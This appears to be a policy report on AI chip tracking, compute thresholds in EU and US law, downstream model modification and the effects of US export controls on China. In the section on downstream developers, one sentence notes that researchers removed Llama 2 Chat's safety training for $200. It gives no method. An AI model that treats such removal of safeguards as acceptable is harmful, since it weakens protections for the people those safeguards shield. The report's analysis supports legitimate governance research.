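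The software covered more than 100,000 chips by then, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026). That equals about 0.5% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in an Epoch AI count. Nvidia gave no start date for the new requirement. It also disclosed no penalty for customers that don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

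The design has a gap for Hopper chips, the generation smuggled most heavily in recent years. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software runs on Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but includes cryptographic proof of identity only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100s and H200s in Operation Gatekeeper were Hopper chips. A reseller that poses as an ordinary business may also fall outside the requirement, because it is not a neocloud.

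Even perfect location data would not show who rents the chips, but it could support the November rule on remote access by confirming how many chips a site has.

### What engineers can build now

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the most systematic review of these technologies, rates 20 mechanisms as deployable now, near-term, in need of research, or speculative. Near-term mechanisms need engineering work but no fundamental research.

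Several ways to monitor computing are deployable now, including cloud providers' billing records and, for finding large sites, electricity meters. Software can distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy across ten types of model when the customer isn't trying to disguise it, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who are. Ansari rates know-your-customer checks for computing power as near-term rather than deployable now, because providers would need to coordinate to catch a customer who splits its orders among them.

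Limits on use built into the chip are much further off. One design would license each chip for a fixed number of computations. After using them up, the chip would need a new licence signed with the regulator's secret key. The chip would check the signature itself, so it would not need a permanent internet connection. At its rated 16-bit peak, an H100 can perform about 2.6 × 10^21 operations in 30 days. If its licence allowed that many, a smuggled H100 running at full speed would stop after a month.

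Engineers have proposed three places to put such a limit:

- **Across the chip.** Thousands of small security blocks would each be able to stop essential functions. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. The blocks have no common protective shell, but an attacker would have many to defeat.
- **In a separate processor.** A guard chip in a sealed enclosure would check everything going in and out of the AI chip. Engineers could protect it more easily, but an attacker would have only one target, and nobody knows how much it would slow the AI chip.
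- **In existing counters.** The H100 already counts its operations. This is the cheapest option, but the manufacturer built the counters for finding faults, and someone who controls the firmware may be able to alter them.

No working prototype of on-chip metering was publicly known when the review appeared. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to 4 years and that the chips would need another 4 years to become widespread, a total of 5.5 to 8 years. The review also argues that the hardware does not have to be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can tell that somebody has tried to break into it. That standard suits a known data centre that officials visit, but it is of little use for a missing chip, because the new owner won't mind leaving signs of tampering.

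Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before they can connect. This would go well beyond the Chip Security Act, under which a signal could show that a chip was in China but could not switch it off. Unless the bill used a simpler mechanism than on-chip metering, a short deadline would require chipmakers to deliver technology they have not yet demonstrated.

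### Tracking under an international agreement

Proposed treaties on advanced AI would track chips for a different purpose, to ensure that no country secretly trains a forbidden model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of these proposals. Seven include a registry of chip locations, and six would track chips from production onward.

In the arrangement Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient, inspectors would follow every new AI chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Governments would normally refuse transfers outside the system, and any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop production. The duty would fall mainly on foundries, packagers and memory makers, which are few enough to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only whether this is technically possible. Politically, it would require China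 to open SMIC's factories to inspectors or close them, which is far more than China must do under any export control.

Chips already sold are the harder problem. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip does not show where it is. Epoch identified facilities that house only 15% of the total, about 3 million chips, though it looked only for large sites.

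A treaty could require governments to declare their existing chips when they join, and inspectors would then have to search for any left undeclared. Satellites can reliably find sites above 10 megawatts, which is enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. That is about 13 times the number that triggers the US rule on remote access and almost five times the number DeepSeek used to train V3. Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to become impractical for smaller sites, because these look like ordinary buildings and employ fewer people who might reveal them.

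The Chip Security Act has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its March version applies when a chip crosses a border or changes hands, so a chip that stays with its foreign owner could remain untracked for years. Software can add tracking to some older chips, but the owner has to install it, and the buyer of a smuggled chip has good reason not to.

### Suspicion, security and privacy

Tracking may make foreign customers suspect that American chips contain hidden access for the US government. Nvidia has campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." *The Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that the bill forbids such features. But the passage it quotes only bars anyone from reading the Act as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that disables a chip outside a set area. That addresses the concern about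 this bill, but Foster's plan for operating licences gives customers some reason to worry about a later one.

China has already acted on this suspicion. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, citing US legislators' calls for tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The regulator presented no public evidence, and China also wants its companies to buy domestic chips, so the accusation may have served a commercial purpose. Still, it came before any tracking requirement existed, which suggests that dropping the bill would not end such accusations.

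New security holes are a more practical concern. Software that runs on thousands of servers and communicates with an outside service gives attackers another way in, and a flaw could affect many data centres at once. Fleet Intelligence reduces this risk because customers can read its code, and TecnoAndroid notes that the software can read data from the chips but not change how they run. Chips that need a licence to operate would be more dangerous. Anyone who stole the signing key could license smuggled chips, and an attack on the licensing office could stop lawful customers from renewing their licences.

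Chip owners may reasonably object to giving Nvidia, their main supplier, a continuous record of how hard their chips are working, since Nvidia could use it when negotiating prices. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software. A location check needs only the chip's identity and the timing of its reply. Commerce could require only those two items and have an independent body run the landmark servers, so that the chipmaker would learn nothing about its customers' workloads.

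## When should a rule bind the AI developer instead of the hardware?

Even a government that knew where every AI chip was would not know whether the models trained on those chips had passed a safety test. BIS can attach conditions to an export licence, as it did for the H200, but only when a shipment needs one. An American developer that buys Nvidia chips for a data centre in Texas exports nothing, so export controls on chips do not affect how it trains, tests or releases a model.

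The developer is also the only company that can do most of what a safety law demands, such as testing a model before release, guarding the weights and reporting what went wrong. If the aim is safe conduct, the law therefore has to bind the developer, and it needs a way to decide which developers it covers.

### Which developers do the laws cover?

Most such laws set their thresholds by training compute. Regulating a model's capabilities would be more direct, as Belfield acknowledges, but developers often discover these only after training, when somebody may already have misused or stolen the model. Developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts because they have to reserve the chips.

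The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain two thresholds in the EU's AI Act. Above 10^23 operations, a model that generates language, images or video normally counts as general-purpose. Its provider must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

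A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the upper threshold, even if training has not started. It can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model. It can also designate a model below the threshold if the model's capabilities or impact are comparable.

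California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 training operations. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, anyone who has trained such a model, or begun to, is a "frontier developer", but most of the duties apply only to developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that smaller ones must still publish basic facts about each model, such as its intended uses and restrictions.

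New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same two numbers after amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

| Law | Training compute | Revenue test | Deadline for incident reports | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | None | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million for most duties | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
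| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | $500 million | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The fines differ more than the duties do. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion earns $1 million in about 26 minutes, whereas 3% of its revenue is $600 million. California's legislators considered a maximum fine of $10 million before reducing it, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A California Legislature analysis describes the fine as applying to large frontier developers, so smaller ones appear to have duties without a matching penalty. SB 53 therefore relies heavily on publicity and on employees, whom it protects from retaliation if they report catastrophic risks, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes.

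The laws also apply at different moments. The EU's duties apply when a company places a model on the European market, wherever the company is based, so they don't cover a model that a developer uses only for its own research. California's duties begin with training, and large developers must send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. The difference matters if the most capable models spend months inside a company before anyone else can use them.

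### Counting the operations

For many language models, the Commission accepts a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, with about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct the weights.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

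6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24

The result is 10% below the EU's upper threshold. But the Commission also counts later training and the generation of private training data, including data the developer discards. If the model generates 5 trillion tokens of training data, at two operations per parameter per token, that adds 10^24 operations. Training on the best tenth of that data adds another 3 × 10^23. The total is then 1.03 × 10^25, so the developer must notify the Commission.

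When a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the formula's result depends on which parameters are counted. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the parameters in use gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, while counting them all gives 6 × 10^25. The lower figure is closer to the arithmetic that the chips performed. By that count, V3, which competed with the leading American models in December 2024, was at about a third of the EU's threshold.

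### Who checks the count?

Developers estimate their own compute, and the Commission lets them use any method they judge accurate to within 30%, provided they document their assumptions. An honest estimate of 9 × 10^24 could therefore reflect a true figure anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. Neither the EU nor the United States had an independent technical way to verify such figures when Ansari reviewed their rules in April 2026.

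A regulator could check a figure against the hardware, using the Commission's other formula:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

At 40% of an H100's rated 16-bit speed, 9 × 10^24 operations take about 263,000 chip-days, or 4,000 chips for 66 days. A cloud company's invoices would show the chip-days but not the percentage of rated speed the chips reached. At 45%, the same chip-days would produce just over 10^25 operations. The regulator would need the training logs to determine the actual total.

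Invoices are more useful for exposing a large lie. A run of 10^26 operations needs about 2.9 million chip-days at 40% of peak, so a developer could not credibly report 263,000. Ansari describes a proposal under which cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold, without reading data or code. The method does not cover developers that own their data centres, and a customer could divide its work among several providers. Electricity use offers a rough check on developer-owned data centres, but no published study has measured how often this check would misidentify other heavy computing as AI training.

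### Why the threshold ages

A threshold for training compute assumes that a model's abilities come mainly from its training. Developers can now get better results from a finished model by letting it reason at length or try a problem many times. A model with 100 billion parameters performs about 2 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens. If it generates 100,000 tokens of reasoning before answering, it performs about a hundred times as many, and none of these operations count towards a training threshold.

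Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. The EU counts the operations used to generate private outputs but not those used to train the large model. Suppose a model with 500 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens, and a developer trains a new model with 30 billion parameters on them. Generating the tokens takes 10^24 operations and training the new model takes 1.8 × 10^23. The total is about an eighth of the EU's upper threshold, however much computing power went into the large model.

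Efficiency gains reduce the computation needed for a given level of capability, even without a larger model to copy. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from 2024, 2025 and 2026 that range from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction each year. The table shows the effect on a capability that originally needed 10^26 operations. The middle row uses an illustrative rate.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
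|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 10 times | 10^25 | 10^24 | 1 year |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

At the slow rate, a legislature can keep up by reviewing its threshold every year. At the fast rate, a capability that was above California's threshold would fall below even the EU's lower one within two years. The estimates differ by a factor of 20 after one year and 400 after two, so nobody can calculate the right threshold in advance.

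The same threshold can also become too strict. Ansari estimates that training compute for frontier systems doubles about every six months, or fourfold each year. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold in the following months. The law would then impose its heaviest duties on many models that are no longer near the frontier, while missing smaller ones that match the leading models of two years earlier.

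A regulator should raise the training-compute threshold as training runs grow if the law is meant to cover only the leading developers, but lower it as training becomes more efficient if the law is meant to catch a fixed danger, such as help with a biological weapon. The EU's law supports raising it, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Ansari cites a recommendation to move the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically.

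The Commission can change the number through secondary legislation. It listed a review among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but Bertuzzi found in April that it had not committed to an update. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the changes take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

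### Company, model or training run?

A law can also apply to companies based on their revenue or research spending. Auditors already check these figures, and thresholds based on them do not become obsolete as algorithms improve. Such thresholds also suit duties that concern the whole organisation. A developer has one security team and one workforce, and it makes little sense for the protection of employees who report wrongdoing to depend on whether the latest model took 9 × 10^25 or 1.1 × 10^26 operations.

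Revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up could raise $2 billion from investors, sell almost nothing and train one of the world's most capable models, yet have only the lighter duties under SB 53. Research spending would be a better test for such a company, but unless the law defined that spending narrowly, the test would also cover large firms whose AI work is harmless.

California's main duties apply only to developers with both a large training run and high revenue. This spares small companies, but a flaw in either test is enough to exclude a developer. If either condition were sufficient, the law would cover a start-up with a large training run and a rich company that distilled its models, but also banks and retailers that train no advanced models. A workable compromise would cover companies that spend heavily on developing general-purpose models and keep a compute threshold for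 newcomers.

Testing the model itself is the most direct way to measure the harm it could do. Two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in what they know about viruses, and a test can reveal the difference. But the result comes too late for duties that should apply during training, such as protecting the weights. The developer also has a reason to want a low score if a high one would bring it under regulation. The EU's power to designate individual models is most useful as a supplement, for a model that turns out to be more capable than expected from its training compute.

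Even a good test of the model may not predict how an AI agent, a system that acts on its own over many steps, will behave once a business uses it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending machine. The business did much better at Anthropic's offices with newer models and a second agent as supervisor. But the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console at the Wall Street Journal, where the people and setting were different and changed the result. The paper concludes that rules that treat a model or system in isolation will probably miss risks that arise in use.

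A training-run threshold remains the best trigger for notification before training, because there is no model to test yet. Rules on security and incident reporting are better applied to the company, and limits on release are better applied to the model.

### Duties on those who modify a model

Many companies adapt a model that somebody else has trained. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) calls them downstream developers and says they can increase risk by making the model more capable or by weakening its safeguards. Either can happen by accident. For example, a company that improves a model's ability to find software flaws for its own security team also makes the model more useful to attackers.

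The EU treats anyone who modifies a model as the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For the model above, which was trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, the limit is 3 × 10^24, equivalent to further training on 5 trillion tokens. If the original model poses systemic risk and the modifier cannot find out or estimate its training compute, the limit is a third of 10^25. Anyone who exceeds the limit when modifying a systemic-risk model takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

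This rule misses the cheapest dangerous changes. Researchers removed Llama 2 Chat's safety training for $200, which would have paid for at most 7 × 10^20 operations even at a very low price of $1 an hour for an H100. The EU's limit in the example is more than 4,000 times higher. A modifier can also connect a model to outside tools, or have several copies work together, without further training. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach the limit and expects it to matter more in future.

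A much lower limit would bring in thousands of companies that do nothing more dangerous than teach a chatbot the names of their products. Williams and colleagues consider three ways to handle this:

- **Regulate modifiers directly.** A regulator could require tests and incident reports, but modifiers are numerous and may not know enough about the original model to assess the change.
- **Make the original developer responsible for foreseeable changes.** It has more money and expertise, but it cannot predict every modification and may forbid harmless ones to protect itself.
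- **Rely on guidance and existing liability law.** This costs the least and leaves the regulator with few means of stopping a dangerous modification.

They recommend issuing guidance now, placing duties on the original developer as part of any law on upstream developers, and placing targeted duties on modifiers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. That order makes sense for models that customers reach over a network, because the original developer holds the weights and can inspect and refuse requests for further training.

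Splitting the duties creates a problem, because no company in the chain sees the whole risk. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, observe that developers know a model's limitations but not its eventual uses, while users know the use but may not know the limitations. They would divide responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew and could control. A developer should have to pass on its test results with the model, or a modifier's duty to assess risk will have little effect.

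### Why nobody can recall released weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control those who modify the model. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, controlled the weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations, unless the owner had published them. A company needed a licence to send controlled weights to many foreign recipients, but it could publish the same weights to the whole world without one.

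The exemption recognised a practical limit of border checks. A border officer can open a crate of servers, but the weights of the largest open models, at about a terabyte, can be sent over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in about 13 minutes. The control's main value would have been to make developers think about where they stored their most valuable files, which they already had commercial reasons to protect. BIS never enforced the control before removing it in November 2026, so its record doesn't show whether it would have worked.

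A company that offers a model over a network can withdraw it in a minute. If it has published the weights, it can delete its own copy and change the licence, but anyone who has downloaded them still has them. Finding these people by their hardware would be hopeless. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a terabyte of weights fits in the memory of 16 H100s, or two standard servers, which is far below the scale at which satellites or electricity meters can pick out a data centre.

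Deletion is uncertain even when a developer has published nothing. Training spreads copies of the weights across many chips and saves intermediate versions. A government could watch the developer erase every known copy and still be unable to prove to a rival government that none had escaped. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. A duty on the developer therefore can't prevent open distribution after the model is released, so the tests have to come before release.

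### Could governments lose these levers altogether?

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided they had to. His plan would ban training above a compute limit, gather all large groups of chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that would make the limit obsolete. Countries would verify one another's compliance.

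He lists 15 developments that could defeat the plan. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, all of them technical: continued efficiency gains, new ways of building AI, and the creation, release or independent spread of a dangerous model. Three of the four he considers reversible are political, such as a refusal to admit inspectors. If he is right, by the time governments reach an agreement, they could have lost the means of enforcing it.

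The argument's weakest assumption is that models below the limit are harmless. At the rates of efficiency improvement Barnett cites, a limit set at a tenth of the computing power a dangerous model needs would protect for between seven months and two years. He proposes restricting AI research as a remedy, which he thinks is feasible partly because few people can advance the frontier and officials could interview them. The failed attempt to restrict RSA encryption is a discouraging precedent, and Barnett accepts that the restriction would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

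Barnett has better grounds for saying that most computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, but inspectors would have to know which ones, and Epoch AI has located only 15% of the chips it counts. He cites the START treaties as a precedent for inspections, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive checks of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. However, a secret research programme can consist of a few people and a file, which would be harder for inspectors to find than the missiles and warheads they counted under START.

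Barnett also defines danger broadly, to include any model that somebody could modify to help build a catastrophic one. A developer would struggle to prove that a highly capable model falls outside that definition. He concedes that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance and concludes that governments should act early. The uncertainty supports modest precautions, such as whistleblower protection and reports on capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks. It provides weaker support for his proposal to limit chip sales to small buyers, which would push them towards the largest cloud companies.

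Much of this matters less to laws like SB 53. Barnett himself says that comprehensive monitoring may not suit a regime based on liability or company reports. One hidden training run can defeat a ban, but a disclosure law that misses one model in ten still informs the government about the other nine. Legislators can also correct the threshold the following year.

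## Have chip controls strengthened the industry they were meant to hold back?

A legislature can correct a badly set training threshold the next year, but a ban on chip sales is harder to undo if it has helped a foreign competitor grow. Critics of the US controls argue that this has happened in China. When Nvidia can't sell there, companies that need AI chips have to buy from Huawei or another Chinese maker. These makers gain customers who would have preferred Nvidia, money to spend on better chips, and more support from a government that no longer trusts foreign suppliers.

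Defenders of the controls reply that the Chinese government wanted its own chip industry long before October 2022 and would have funded one anyway. They add that a shortage of good chips has slowed China's AI developers, which was the aim. The two positions are partly compatible, because a ban can help Chinese chipmakers, who sell AI chips, while hurting Chinese developers, who buy them.

### China's chip policy before 2022

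China set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, and Chinese investors soon began bidding for foreign chip companies. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes the American reaction. In 2016 the US Commerce Secretary, Penny Pritzker, complained of "massive, non-market-based state intervention" in the industry. The government blocked a Chinese fund from acquiring the American assets of the German company Aixtron, and in 2017 it stopped a state-run investor from buying the American chip designer Lattice. Huawei announced its Ascend AI chips in October 2018, seven months before the US added it to the Entity List.

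Chinese research was also becoming less dependent on American work. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) traces scientific phrases in Chinese patents to the countries whose researchers used them in papers, and concludes that Chinese inventors rely increasingly on Chinese science. The study covers all technologies, so it doesn't show how much this trend applies to chipmaking.

This history makes it unlikely that the controls created China's drive for self-reliance. But state money alone could not give Huawei willing customers. China's internet companies kept buying Nvidia's chips, which were faster and had mature software, until the controls gave them a reason to consider alternatives. The year 2022 is also an imprecise starting point for measuring the controls' effects, because the United States had begun cutting Huawei off from its technology in 2019.

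### Who sells AI chips in China

The market research firm IDC counts shipments of AI chips in China. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* gives IDC's figures for 2025, and *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, by Baptista and Pan, gives those for the first half of 2026. The column for early 2025 is calculated from the growth rates in the later report.

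| | First half of 2025 | All of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI chips | about 1.9 million | about 4 million | 2.01 million |
| Nvidia | 1.21 million (64%) | 2.2 million (55%) | 678,000 (34%) |
| Huawei | over 300,000 (16%) | 812,000 (20%) | 572,000 (28%) |
| All Chinese makers | no figure | 1.65 million (41%) | at least 47% |

Critics of the controls are right that Chinese chipmakers have gained customers. Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips in early 2026 than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped up to 270,000 more. Nine of the eleven Chinese makers that IDC tracks increased their shipments. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7% of the market, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%.

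The exact shares are less certain. IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it counted or whether they included smuggled ones. The investment bank Bernstein projected that Nvidia's share would fall from about 40% in 2025 to 8% in 2026, according to TrendForce. The two firms may be measuring different things, such as units and revenue. Counting units also gives weak and strong chips equal weight. Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* rates Huawei's new Ascend 950PR at up to 2,000 trillion operations per second with 4-bit numbers. That gives it a TPP of 8,000, against about 12,800 for the older 910C and 15,800 for Nvidia's H100.

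The same figures support the claim that Chinese developers are short of chips. By the calculation above, total shipments grew by only about 5% in a year, although IDC expected 19% for 2026 as a whole. Nvidia's worldwide data-centre revenue rose by 110% in the year to October 2026 (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval*). The two growth rates are not directly comparable, because revenue also rises when chips become more powerful and expensive. But Chinese makers seem mostly to have replaced Nvidia's lost sales, with little left over to meet growing demand.

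Revenue estimates support the same conclusion. Huang said in August 2025 that China could be a $50 billion market for Nvidia, growing by 50% a year, though he was lobbying for access to it and the figure may be too high. Morgan Stanley estimates Chinese suppliers' 2026 revenue at about $21 billion, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Wccftech. Huawei's AI chips could bring in about $12 billion of that, according to Digital Citizen's *Huawei may take control of China's AI chip market*. Nvidia's data-centre business took in that much about every ten days in the quarter to October. Huawei has more money for research than it would have had without the controls, but far less than Nvidia.

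Nvidia's revenue from China has almost disappeared. In the quarter to October 2026, its licensed sales there were about half of its H20 sales in early 2025, and it assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China in its forecast for the next quarter.

### Which government closed the market?

Soon after Washington agreed in July 2025 to license the H20 again, Beijing turned against the chip. Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025) describes a Chinese ban on security grounds, after which Nvidia reportedly stopped production. TrendForce says only that Beijing urged technology companies to avoid the H20.

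Much the same happened with the H200. Beijing restricted imports of the chip after Washington had allowed sales. Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped shipping, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Beijing has also pushed government agencies and companies to adopt domestic chips, as Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026) reports.

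By 2026, Huawei owed part of its new business to Beijing. Even if the United States had lifted every control that year, Nvidia might still have sold few chips in China. Those who say that Washington handed the market to Huawei can still reasonably argue that the controls turned Beijing against Nvidia. Beijing let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips freely for years and began to discourage them only after Washington had shown that it could cut off the supply. The controls may have persuaded Chinese officials that depending on Nvidia was riskier than using worse chips.

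Beijing had to withdraw demands that Chinese developers train models on domestic chips, because these were not a clear alternative to Nvidia's, according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese chips are catching up faster at running finished models than at training new ones. IDC's figures are consistent with this. Shipments of graphics processors (GPUs), the type most widely used for training, fell by 26% in the first half of 2026, while shipments of other AI chips, including many designed for running models, rose by almost 80%. Four Chinese makers supplied 95% of these non-GPU chips.

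The change raises the developers' costs as well as reducing performance. Fortune (2026) describes a survey of 60 executives at Chinese companies, 80% of whom said their spending on computing infrastructure was over budget, mostly because of AI projects. The survey is small, and AI projects exceed their budgets in other countries too.

### What studies of earlier controls found

Economists have tested whether export controls make Chinese companies more innovative, but they have not yet tested this with the AI chip rules. The most careful study, *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), examines a rule from 2007. The draft rule restricted 77 categories of goods with possible military uses, but BIS dropped 18 of them from the final version after a review. Using data from 2000 to 2013, the study compares Chinese companies that had imported goods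 that stayed restricted with companies that had imported only the dropped ones.

The affected companies' imports of restricted goods from the United States fell in value by 89.5% relative to the comparison group. They could not replace all of these goods from other countries, since their total imports of them fell by 55.4%. Their research spending rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Their Chinese suppliers' patent applications related to the restricted goods more than quadrupled.

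There are several reasons for caution. BIS chose which goods to drop partly by asking whether other countries sold them, so the two groups of importers may have differed from the start. When Liu and colleagues paired companies that had been alike before 2007, the increase in patents remained, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant. They also had to identify suppliers from 2014 tax invoices, so a company that became a supplier because of the controls would look as if it had always been one. The affected companies' sales also fell by 3.4%, despite the increase in innovation.

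Companies on the Entity List have fared much worse. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compared 149 of them with similar unlisted companies between 2012 and 2024. It estimates that listing reduced revenue by 58%, total assets by 36% and employment by 33%, with no significant effect on solvency. The authors work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government.

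The sample is a small part of the 1,227 Chinese entries on the list, and it includes only companies with at least three years of accounts after listing. It therefore leaves out companies that closed quickly, which may make the damage look too small. The damage would look too large if listed companies moved their business to new affiliates that the data do not connect to them. The results cover companies that lost access to almost all American goods, so they are weak evidence about a chipmaker whose foreign competitors have to leave the market.

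Listed companies also seem to patent less. In *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) compared 182 listed companies with unlisted ones, in a sample of about 28,000 Chinese companies that regularly filed patents between 2006 and 2021. They gave more weight to unlisted companies with similar characteristics and patents. The number and quality of the listed companies' patents fell, and companies that had previously worked with American inventors accounted for the whole decline. A listed company might also file fewer patents to keep its work secret, which would look like less innovation in the data.

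Studies disagree on whether sanctions led Chinese companies to spend more on research. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched sanctioned companies with similar unsanctioned ones from 2015 to 2022 and found no increase. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* covers companies on the Chinese stock market from 2017 to 2022 and finds that research spending and patent applications rose. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* compares sanctioned manufacturers on the stock market with others and finds that research intensity rose 16.58% in the following year, partly because of government subsidies.

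The last of these estimates may be misleading. Research intensity usually means research spending as a share of sales, so it can rise just because sales fall. If a company's sales dropped by 14% and its research budget stayed the same, its research intensity would rise by about 16%. Albertson and colleagues estimate that revenue fell by 35% in the first year after listing. Publicly traded companies also find it easier to raise money than most, and may not represent the rest. The role of subsidies nevertheless supports part of the critics' case, that sanctions attract state support.

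The studies agree more closely about suppliers. *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2024) found that targeted companies and their customers suffered, while companies further up the supply chain became more productive and produced more original inventions. Cao and colleagues also found a modest increase in patents in fields that supply technology to the sanctioned ones. For AI chips, the suppliers are Chinese chip designers, which sell to developers that can no longer buy from Nvidia. Huawei is harder to classify because it is both a supplier and a company on the US Entity List.

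Patents are also an imperfect measure of the ability to make advanced chips, which the controls are meant to limit. A company can file many patents for ways to work around a missing machine and still make worse chips than it could have with the machine. Many of the goods covered by the 2007 rule were also easier to replace than an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine.

### DeepSeek and the value of scarcity

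Critics also argue that a shortage of chips forces developers to use them more efficiently, and that the methods they discover may be worth more than the chips they lost. Before DeepSeek became famous, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) argued in *Whack-a-Chip* that such efficiency gains had eroded the American advantage. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a January 2025 Brookings commentary that drew the same lesson from DeepSeek, suggesting that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress.

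DeepSeek did save a lot of computation. Its V3 model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it needs about an eighteenth of the arithmetic of a conventional model of the same size. Its engineers did much of the training with 8-bit numbers, which a chip handles faster than 16-bit ones. They also compressed the record of earlier text that a model keeps in memory. According to the company's technical report, the final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, worth $5.6 million at $2 an hour. That figure leaves out earlier research and failed experiments.

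DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but that the ban on advanced chips was. He also estimated that Chinese developers needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because they lagged in both training methods and data. By his estimate, any efficiency that Chinese developers had gained from scarcity since 2022 had not yet closed the gap.

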